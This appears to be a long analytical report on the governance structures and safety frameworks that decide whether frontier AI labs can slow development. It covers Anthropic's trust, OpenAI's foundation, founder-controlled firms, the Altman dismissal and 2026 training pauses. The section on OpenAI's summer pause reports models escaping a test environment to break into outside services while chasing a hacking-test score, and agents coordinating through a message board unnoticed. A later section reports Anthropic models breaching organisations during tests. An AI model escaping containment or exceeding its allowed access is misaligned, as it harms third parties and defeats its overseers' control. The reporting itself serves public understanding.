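Critics have long doubted that the trust could resist Anthropic's stockholders. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and called these provisions failsafes for an experimental design. AI Lab Watch objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had neither published the details nor shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a scholarly paper that considered this investor power the key difference between Anthropic's structure and OpenAI's.

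Mowshowitz concludes from his close reading of the S-1 that the founders and employees, voting together, can overrule the trust. The filing's cover page confirms the founders' 50.1% and a special class of employee shares with votes on "certain limited matters". It does not list those matters or give the majority required, so the claim that they can overrule the trust rests on his reading.

Mowshowitz reports that Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares that employees have pledged to give away. If he is right, the employees who have promised the most to charity matter most in a dispute. The founders might find it hard to win them over to a plan that looked reckless, but these employees might also side with founders they know against five trustees they rarely meet.

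The structure would then protect a slowdown that the founders want much better than one they oppose. If Amodei postponed a model by six months and the share price halved, outside investors could not outvote the founders or replace the directors the trust chose. If the trustees wanted the delay and the founders didn't, the trustees could change the board, but the founders could appeal to the staff and possibly overrule the trustees.

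Outside shareholders would have difficulty defending the trust in court. Sharma explains that an investor or group can enforce the trust agreement only if it has held at least 10% of a category of voting shares for a year and keeps them throughout the lawsuit. The category excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares the trustees own. Judging from the founders' holdings, 10% of the Class A shares cost roughly $60 billion at the offer price. The trustees, the company and Founder LLC can enforce the agreement without meeting that threshold, but the company and the founders are the most likely opponents in such a lawsuit.

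Anthropic's business partners have influence beyond any voting power. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and that Amazon's stake may not exceed 12%. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money to pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of stock when Anthropic went public. None of these companies could order Amodei to speed up, but they could make a slowdown more expensive, and Google's conditions would take effect without a vote.

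Each founder also has a personal stake, which was worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The pledge weakens the financial motive but doesn't remove it, because a higher share price also means more money for the causes they support.

### OpenAI: a foundation that appoints the board

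OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. When it reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's announcement, the foundation held about 26% of the business, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can remove them at any time, so its power does not depend on the size of its stake.

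The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities connected with their states, and either could have tried to block OpenAI's reorganisation. Both negotiated conditions before letting it go ahead. The most important condition for a slowdown is that the directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, must always balance their company's mission against shareholders' financial interests.

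This makes a shareholder suit over a safety delay at OpenAI even less likely to succeed. It also means the directors' reasons for a delay matter. The condition clearly covers them if they postpone a model because it might help someone build a weapon, but they might have to rely on the ordinary balancing duty if they only want to give workers and governments time to adapt.

The agreements also give powers to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the foundation's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it when the attorneys general approved the deal. The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable general power.

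The agreement's only example of a halt is halting a release, which need not slow research. To make OpenAI postpone a training run, or keep a new model from the researchers who build the next one, the committee would have to rely on its broader power to demand safety measures. OpenAI might accept that this power extends that far, but nobody has tested it in public.

Overlap between the two boards also limits the foundation's independence, because a foundation director who doubted a decision of OpenAI Group would usually have taken part in making it. At the time of the reorganisation, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. The agreement with Delaware required the foundation to have at least one more director without a seat on the OpenAI Group board within a year.

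The attorneys general can enforce the terms or agree to change them, and they must receive notice of significant changes in governance. One critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune in June 2026 that if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask them to change the terms. A weakness of the arrangement is that its strongest safeguards depend on elected officials who have many other things to do.

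### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX: founders with most of the votes

Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of a class of shares that carry ten votes each. Alphabet's annual reports put their combined voting power at slightly more than half, so together they can elect every director, although neither has a majority alone. They leave the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to run the company. He could order Google DeepMind to slow down, or overrule its leaders if they tried to slow down on their own.

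Google DeepMind's leaders have much less legal protection than Amodei. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would have given it more autonomy. Google ended those talks without agreeing to one, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021. Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu can argue for a slowdown, and Alphabet may listen because it values their judgment, but neither can stop Pichai from assigning the work to someone else.

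Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman, and holds about 61% of the votes, according to the company's shareholder filings. If the directors tried to remove him over a slowdown, he could replace them. He could also ignore directors who wanted a slowdown. The Straits Times reports that Meta resisted shareholder activists on children's safety for years before it agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle the issue. Zuckerberg's control protected Meta from those activists, and it could also protect the company from investors who opposed a slowdown.

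Elon Musk's position is similar. SpaceX now owns xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, and the Straits Times describes SpaceX's 2026 offering as concentrating power with Musk. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024, CNBC reported in 2025, which shows that a company's owners can remove a public purpose from its charter.

Zuckerberg and Musk can probably order a slowdown more easily than anyone else in the American industry, since neither needs to persuade a trust, a foundation or a group of co-founders. For the same reason, hardly anyone inside their companies can make them slow down.

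### Chinese developers

Founders or managers also tend to control the main Chinese developers, though less information is public. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, owns about a fifth of the company and, according to press reports, holds more than half of the votes. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, and corporate records from early 2025 showed that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled about 84% of the firm. Either man could presumably slow his company's research without asking investors.

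Alibaba and Tencent have more dispersed owners. At Alibaba, a partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate most of the directors, which lets managers keep control with a small share of the stock. Tencent has no special founder shares. Its largest shareholder, the Dutch investment group Prosus, owns a little under a quarter of the stock, and its co-founder Ma Huateng owns less than a tenth. Ma runs the company, but he would need other shareholders' support to win a contested vote.

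Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Moonshot AI was run by Yang Zhilin, one of its founders, and Alibaba was among its large investors. Alibaba was also a rival, which could complicate a slowdown because it might welcome a pause at Moonshot as a competitor but oppose it as a shareholder.

The Chinese state can intervene as well. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Since 2023, regulators have required security assessments of many generative AI services before the public can use them. These powers let the government hold back a release. They could also let it resist a company that wanted to slow down against national policy, though there is no public case of this. None of the Chinese developers is known to have an independent body that can halt a release on safety grounds, as OpenAI's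 committee can.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board is the only board of a frontier developer to have openly removed a chief executive against his will. When it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the nonprofit board controlled the whole organisation. Its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and Altman had helped design that arrangement, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

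The board had six members. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and the board's chair. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On Friday 17 November, those four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and gave almost no details. Brockman resigned the same day.

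Nobody disputed that the board had the legal right to remove Altman. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Investors could not vote the directors out and could only try to persuade them, so over the weekend they pressed for Altman's return.

The directors refused at first. They had appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, but she wanted Altman back. Late on Sunday they replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch. They also approached Anthropic about a merger under Amodei's leadership, but he declined. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) presents his refusal as a sign of Anthropic's commitment to independence. A merger would have combined two of the leading rivals, so it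 might have changed the race more than Altman's dismissal could.

Within hours of Shear's appointment, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. On the same Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter calling on the whole board to resign and reinstate both men. The signatories threatened to join the new laboratory if the board refused, and wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. About 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed when the letter became public, and the number soon passed 700. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

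Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. Microsoft owned the data centres that OpenAI used and had a licence to much of its technology, so the staff could have continued similar work there with little interruption. They also had money at stake, because investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

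Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman regained his board seat the following March.

### What the inquiry and later testimony established

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. After interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents, the firm found that trust between Altman and the previous board had broken down. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors had believed that dismissing him would reduce problems within management, and had not foreseen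 how much it would destabilise the company.

The summary explicitly ruled out several motives, including concern about product safety and about "the pace of development". This is the most direct evidence on whether the directors were trying to slow OpenAI down. It is not fully independent, because the new board commissioned the inquiry and OpenAI never published the full report. But the directors who left have given broadly consistent accounts. Toner said in a May 2024 interview that Altman had withheld information from the board for years. She said, for example, that he had not told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT and had given it inaccurate information about some of the company's safety processes.

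Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He described a 52-page memorandum he had written at the independent directors' request, which accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the evidence had come from Murati. Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened. His testimony is about honesty and management, and nothing in it suggests that he or the other directors planned to pause training or postpone a model.

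Safety played some part in the dispute. A board cannot judge whether a model is safe if the chief executive gives it false information, so the complaint about candour was partly a complaint about oversight. According to the staff letter, directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. That view makes sense for a nonprofit whose purpose is to benefit humanity, but it gave employees little reason to support the directors.

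### Formal power and the power to leave

The directors had full legal authority but still lost, because OpenAI depended on employees who were free to leave. If 700 of them had gone to Microsoft, the board would have controlled a brand, some model weights and a contract for computing time, with hardly anyone to use them. Their departure probably wouldn't have slowed AI development for long, since they would have resumed the same work for a richer employer.

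Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in May 2024 that these events showed self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments need to regulate AI companies. The events are good evidence for a narrower claim, that a board with little support among the staff cannot remove a popular chief executive without explaining why. The four directors might have done better if they had published their evidence on the first day or secured Murati's support in advance.

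Anthropic's investors and customers called that weekend to ask whether the same thing could happen there, and Brian Israel, its general counsel, told them it could not. The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, but a board majority they had chosen could, and Google or Amazon could then offer the staff jobs as Microsoft did. If Mowshowitz is right about the override, the founders and employees would not need to threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did, because they would have a legal right to defeat the trust by vote.

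It is much harder to infer what would have happened if OpenAI's board had tried to slow down research. The employees were choosing between Altman and a board that would not explain its decision, rather than between a faster and a slower company, and the value of their shares was also at risk. Some might have accepted a six-month delay if the directors had given good reasons and kept Altman in charge. Others might have quit sooner, since a delay would have threatened their work as well as their shares.

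The staff's power could also help a chief executive who wanted to slow down. If Altman had ordered a pause in 2023, a board that tried to overrule him would have faced the same loyal workforce and might also have lost. Many employees called for restraint in the July 2026 letter on pacing, but its signers could still leave a company that slowed down alone.

Employees who want more caution have less leverage than those who want their chief executive reinstated, unless they act in large numbers. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, could not change the company's priorities. He resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic two weeks later. OpenAI lost an experienced safety researcher, but his departure did not stop any of its training runs.

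## What companies have promised to do about rivals

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on what safeguards a model's capabilities require and when the company would hold the model back. In some of them, executives also state what they would do if caution meant losing ground to a rival. These clauses are evidence of how leaders who can order a slowdown expect to use that power.

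A company can promise to stop regardless of what its rivals do. It can make the promise depend on how rivals behave, for example by reserving the right to relax its safeguards if others have none. Or it can promise to slow down only while it has a lead.

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The promise has no exception for competition, but each company sets its own thresholds. In their own policies, the companies commit more cautiously where rivals are concerned.

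### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race without time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to individual agreements but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

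The clause applies only when OpenAI is behind, and OpenAI decides whether the other project is careful enough and close enough. Anthropic passed OpenAI on Epoch AI's index more than once in 2026, and OpenAI responded with new models. That does not prove a breach, because a higher test score does not mean a better-than-even chance of AGI. To use the clause, executives would have to tell investors and staff that a rival was about to win. The charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of capabilities, which gives executives a reason to keep competing.

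Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had published new principles that left out its charter's promise to step aside. Earlier that month, Altman had compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. Helping one project finish first would fit poorly with that view. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company had stopped repeating the promise but had not formally withdrawn it.

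### OpenAI's right to relax its safeguards

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. These requirements apply whatever rivals do, unless OpenAI invokes a section on "marginal risk", the danger one more model adds when other dangerous models already exist.

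Under that section, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared, focusing on OpenAI's summary that "we may adjust our requirements".

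The conditions require OpenAI to remain more careful than the least careful developer, but a slight difference would be enough. They also do not cover every way a rival can influence OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff, considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's careless release could therefore make an OpenAI model look acceptable without any public announcement. The group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

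OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it determined that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had temporarily slowed its scaling and would revise the framework. Most of the old text dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new practices.

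By November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a stricter approach in which OpenAI required safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. The paper does not commit OpenAI to these practices, and the company keeps its right to relax safeguards until a new framework removes it. OpenAI did not use that right in August, when it slowed down without asking its rivals to do the same.

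### Anthropic's move from a pause to a lead

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which required stricter precautions as models became more dangerous. If Anthropic scaled faster than it could follow the safety procedures, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

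Anthropic kept the core of this promise in the 2024 and 2025 editions, committing not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A footnote in both editions let it lower the requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, although many readers took the promise as unconditional.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". Its promises to delay now depend on its competitors and concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

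| Anthropic's position when it has a highly capable model | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have one or soon will, and all can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
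| Competitors have one or soon will, and at least one cannot make that argument | No promised delay |

Anthropic would be freest to continue development in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is also the situation where the race models predict the most danger. But if it justifies going ahead by pointing to the risk from other companies' AI models, it must publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs, how much the comparison influenced the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to seek regulation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto this kind of report.

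### How Anthropic would judge its lead

Anthropic does not say how many months count as a "significant lead", define "soon", or name an outside measure such as Epoch AI's index. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to judge how close rivals are. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these situations applies.

Another company usually matches a record on Epoch's index within a few months. If a few months counts as soon, the promise to use a lead for safety would rarely apply. It would be more likely to apply to a one-year lead like GPT-4's.

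A model must also meet the policy's definition of highly capable, which Anthropic has revised twice. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI.

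Doubling the rate of progress is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI greatly accelerated research but overall progress stayed constant, perhaps because new ideas had become harder to find. The 1.9-fold research speedup from AI that METR estimated at Anthropic would not be enough by itself to cross the threshold.

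The Mythos-class models that Anthropic had in February 2026 met at most one of the two conditions. Amodei later claimed that they had given the company a lead of several months, which might count as significant. But Anthropic had not judged them highly capable in this sense, so the promise did not apply, though the company still held the models back from general release.

In April 2026, Anthropic stated in version 3.1 of its policy that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. It added that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, even in cases its promises did not cover. This allows executives to pause but does not require them to. Anthropic (2026) described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy. Version 3.4 keeps the lead condition in the same words.

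### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels at which a model needs stronger protection. In the February 2025 version, the company recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether other developers used them too. This condition is broader than OpenAI's, which applies only after a rival has built or released a dangerous system. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research, so its framework can affect more than release dates.

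In its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, Meta promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of several catastrophic scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk. If a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that the promise did not apply because its own model would not "uniquely" enable the scenario.

xAI relied more on numbers in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. For example, a model could answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These were conditions for deployment, so xAI could meet all of them while training its next model at full speed. They had the advantage that an outsider could check some of them, which is much harder with a "strong argument" or a "significant lead".

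Little is publicly known about how Chinese developers would handle a conflict between safety and competition. Z.ai made the Seoul promise. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed separate commitments on matters such as safety testing and transparency. Neither document explains what a company would do if it had a lead.

### What Anthropic told its investors

When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it repeated that it was reluctant to slow down alone. It would accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors with nearly the same access as an employee) whatever its rivals did. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1 registration statement, it would take the other steps in Amodei's pacing proposal only if the rest of the industry did too. He adds that Anthropic presented recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan and expected to lose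 to rivals without achieving it.

Anthropic also warned that it might develop new models too quickly to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list every risk they can think of in IPO filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic plans to do. Anthropic's position on pacing is stronger evidence because it matches the company's safety policy.

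Anthropic still took some steps alone soon afterwards, including the postponed pretraining run and the 14-day waiting period. A company that refuses to promise to slow down alone may still do so briefly, but investors had no reason to expect a long slowdown.

### The case against promising alone

Anthropic mainly defended version 3.0 by arguing that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would set the pace. It added that it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy, so the world could end up less safe than if it had continued. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

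Anthropic's argument against pausing is strongest when its nearest rival is much less careful. In August 2026 the nearest rival was OpenAI, which had just slowed down for its own safety reasons. A pause at Anthropic would have given the lead to a company that was also taking precautions, so safety would have suffered less than Anthropic assumes. The argument also does not rule out slowing down while ahead, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead." Anthropic's promise about a significant lead amounts to a promise to do this, though the company can stop before the lead is gone.

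A second defence is that strict promises can make a company less honest. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. The judgment also appeared to be getting harder. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like.

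The incentive remains under the new policy. Anthropic has promised to use a lead for safety only if it declares a model highly capable, finds that no competitor is close, and believes its lead is significant. It has a financial interest in all three judgments, and any one of them could free it from the promise. The evidence is ambiguous enough that executives could sincerely conclude that a condition has not been met.

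An Anthropic employee who pushed for the change replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, and had always warned that it might do so if others made no similar ones. The employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause even if others did not. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post answered that if the commitment had always been conditional, Anthropic could have written that directly, so the change was massive. Both have a point, because the text did include the right to revise, but an explicit promise to pause made continuing more embarrassing than it is under the new wording.

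Conditional promises could work better if several companies made them. If every leading developer promised to match the others' precautions, each could slow down without fear of falling behind. But Anthropic requires strong evidence about all the relevant competitors, so a single reckless or secretive company would release it from its promise. And if every company waits for such evidence, none is obliged to act first.

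### Who can enforce the promises

No outsider has a clear right to make OpenAI follow its charter. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could cite the charter in a dispute over whether the company was serving its mission, but the clause on assisting a rival leaves most of the decisions to OpenAI. The *Preparedness Framework* has stronger enforcement behind it because the Safety and Security Committee can halt releases.

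Anthropic calls its policy a voluntary framework. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees can veto some risk reports, but they cannot veto changes to the policy that gives them this power. They do elect most of the directors who vote on those changes. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

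Anthropic's record shows how easily a company can change a policy it wrote itself. In 2024 it admitted several small lapses, including a set of tests that it finished three days late. The delay was trivial and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily, but the company also changed the rule it had broken. It blamed the three-month interval between tests for rushed work and extended it to six months.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act adds some outside pressure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic, with third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, takes in that much in about eight minutes. Developers can choose which promises to put in the document they file. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) published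 a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, while its *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. The governance framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and, for some risks, to those it uses internally.

Employees may be the most effective check on Anthropic's promises about rivals, since they can see the internal models and the evidence about competitors. Anthropic lets them report violations anonymously and has promised not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Since July 2026, however, it has guaranteed the complete risk reports to only 200 of its roughly 5,300 employees. The rest get a version with some sensitive details removed.

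## The delays companies have made

Frontier developers began occasionally holding back models in 2019, long before most of them had written policies on when to do so. In the early cases, they postponed releases but continued their research. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or postponed some of their training.

### Before 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. (Amodei led the research team that built it, as Tech Trenches points out.) OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI continued its research and announced the far larger GPT-3 in 2020.

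Google built capable chatbots before OpenAI, including Meena in 2020 and LaMDA in 2021. It kept them from the public, partly because they might give false or offensive answers under Google's name. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public four months later. The technology writer M.G. Siegler argues in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) that Google should have had a years-long head start. Caution explains only part of Google's delay, because the company also had a search business that a chatbot could harm.

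Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it began offering Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The delay lasted about a year, and OpenAI released a chatbot to the public during that time.

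OpenAI also spent months testing and improving its models before releasing them. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, finished training in early 2022, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*. GPT-4 finished that August, more than six months before its release. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed, OpenAI wrote in 2023. The board had no say over which models to train.

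OpenAI and Google made shorter delays in 2025. In June Altman postponed an open-weight model after what he called an unexpected and amazing result, according to a TechCrunch report that the Greek site Liberal.gr relayed. In July he postponed it again, indefinitely, for more safety tests, explaining that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were public. OpenAI released the model in August. In December Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think to subscribers after delays for safety evaluations, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*.

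Models also run late for ordinary reasons. Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but late that year Amodei said only that it would arrive "at some point". The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* compared this to delays and disappointing results at other companies. A company chooses how to explain a late model, so it could present a technical problem as caution.

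### Anthropic withholds Mythos

The longest delay of 2026 was for Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Constantin, Anthropic had the first of these models in February but let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them until their general release in June, while it built stronger safeguards against misuse.

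Amodei gave this account in an October reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that had criticised Anthropic. He listed the delay among nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer.

Holding back a release limits who can use a model only if the company can keep everyone else out. An unauthorised group gained access to Mythos the day Anthropic announced it in April, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic could also still use the models in its own research during the delay, so the delay may have slowed customers much more than it slowed development of the next generation.

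### OpenAI stops training in the summer

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were trying to do well on a test of hacking skills. OpenAI responded in several steps, which it described in August and September.

It first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

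On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It then halted any work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company also told the White House it planned to delay the model's release.

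OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer because it wanted smaller experiments to show that its safeguards worked and that the models behaved as intended. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), though some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI did not need to finish it before releasing the current one on 3 September.

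OpenAI continued work on customer products, smaller training runs and other research during the pause, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. She adds that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. But Mia Glaese, who leads its safety and alignment work, said in August that "we are very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

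OpenAI gave slightly different explanations for the pause. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, and also cited Astra's capabilities. In September it wrote that it had paused some training for two weeks after the incident to secure its systems. Each explanation probably accounts for a different part of the slowdown. The break-in revealed weak containment, while the Critical rating triggered a rule OpenAI had already written. The restrictions on Astra are therefore some of the best evidence that a safety framework can change what a company does.

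Before the slowdown, OpenAI had not acted on warning signs. Its staff noticed in late May that agents were communicating through a message board, but did not stop the work or tell senior colleagues, according to the blog post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes the missed signals. OpenAI's leaders could stop training quickly once they knew about the problem, but they depended on employees to recognise and report it.

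### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic did not immediately follow OpenAI in pausing. It argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By then, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in July.

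On 31 August Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a simulated workplace or computer system in which a model practises tasks. Pausing only the riskier ones lets a company keep training a model on tasks such as mathematics while it repairs the environments where the model could do damage. The pause was narrower than OpenAI's, which covered all RL on its latest deployment models.

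Meta's case is the least detailed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that in September Zuckerberg said the company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as able to manage its own risks.

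### The September pause

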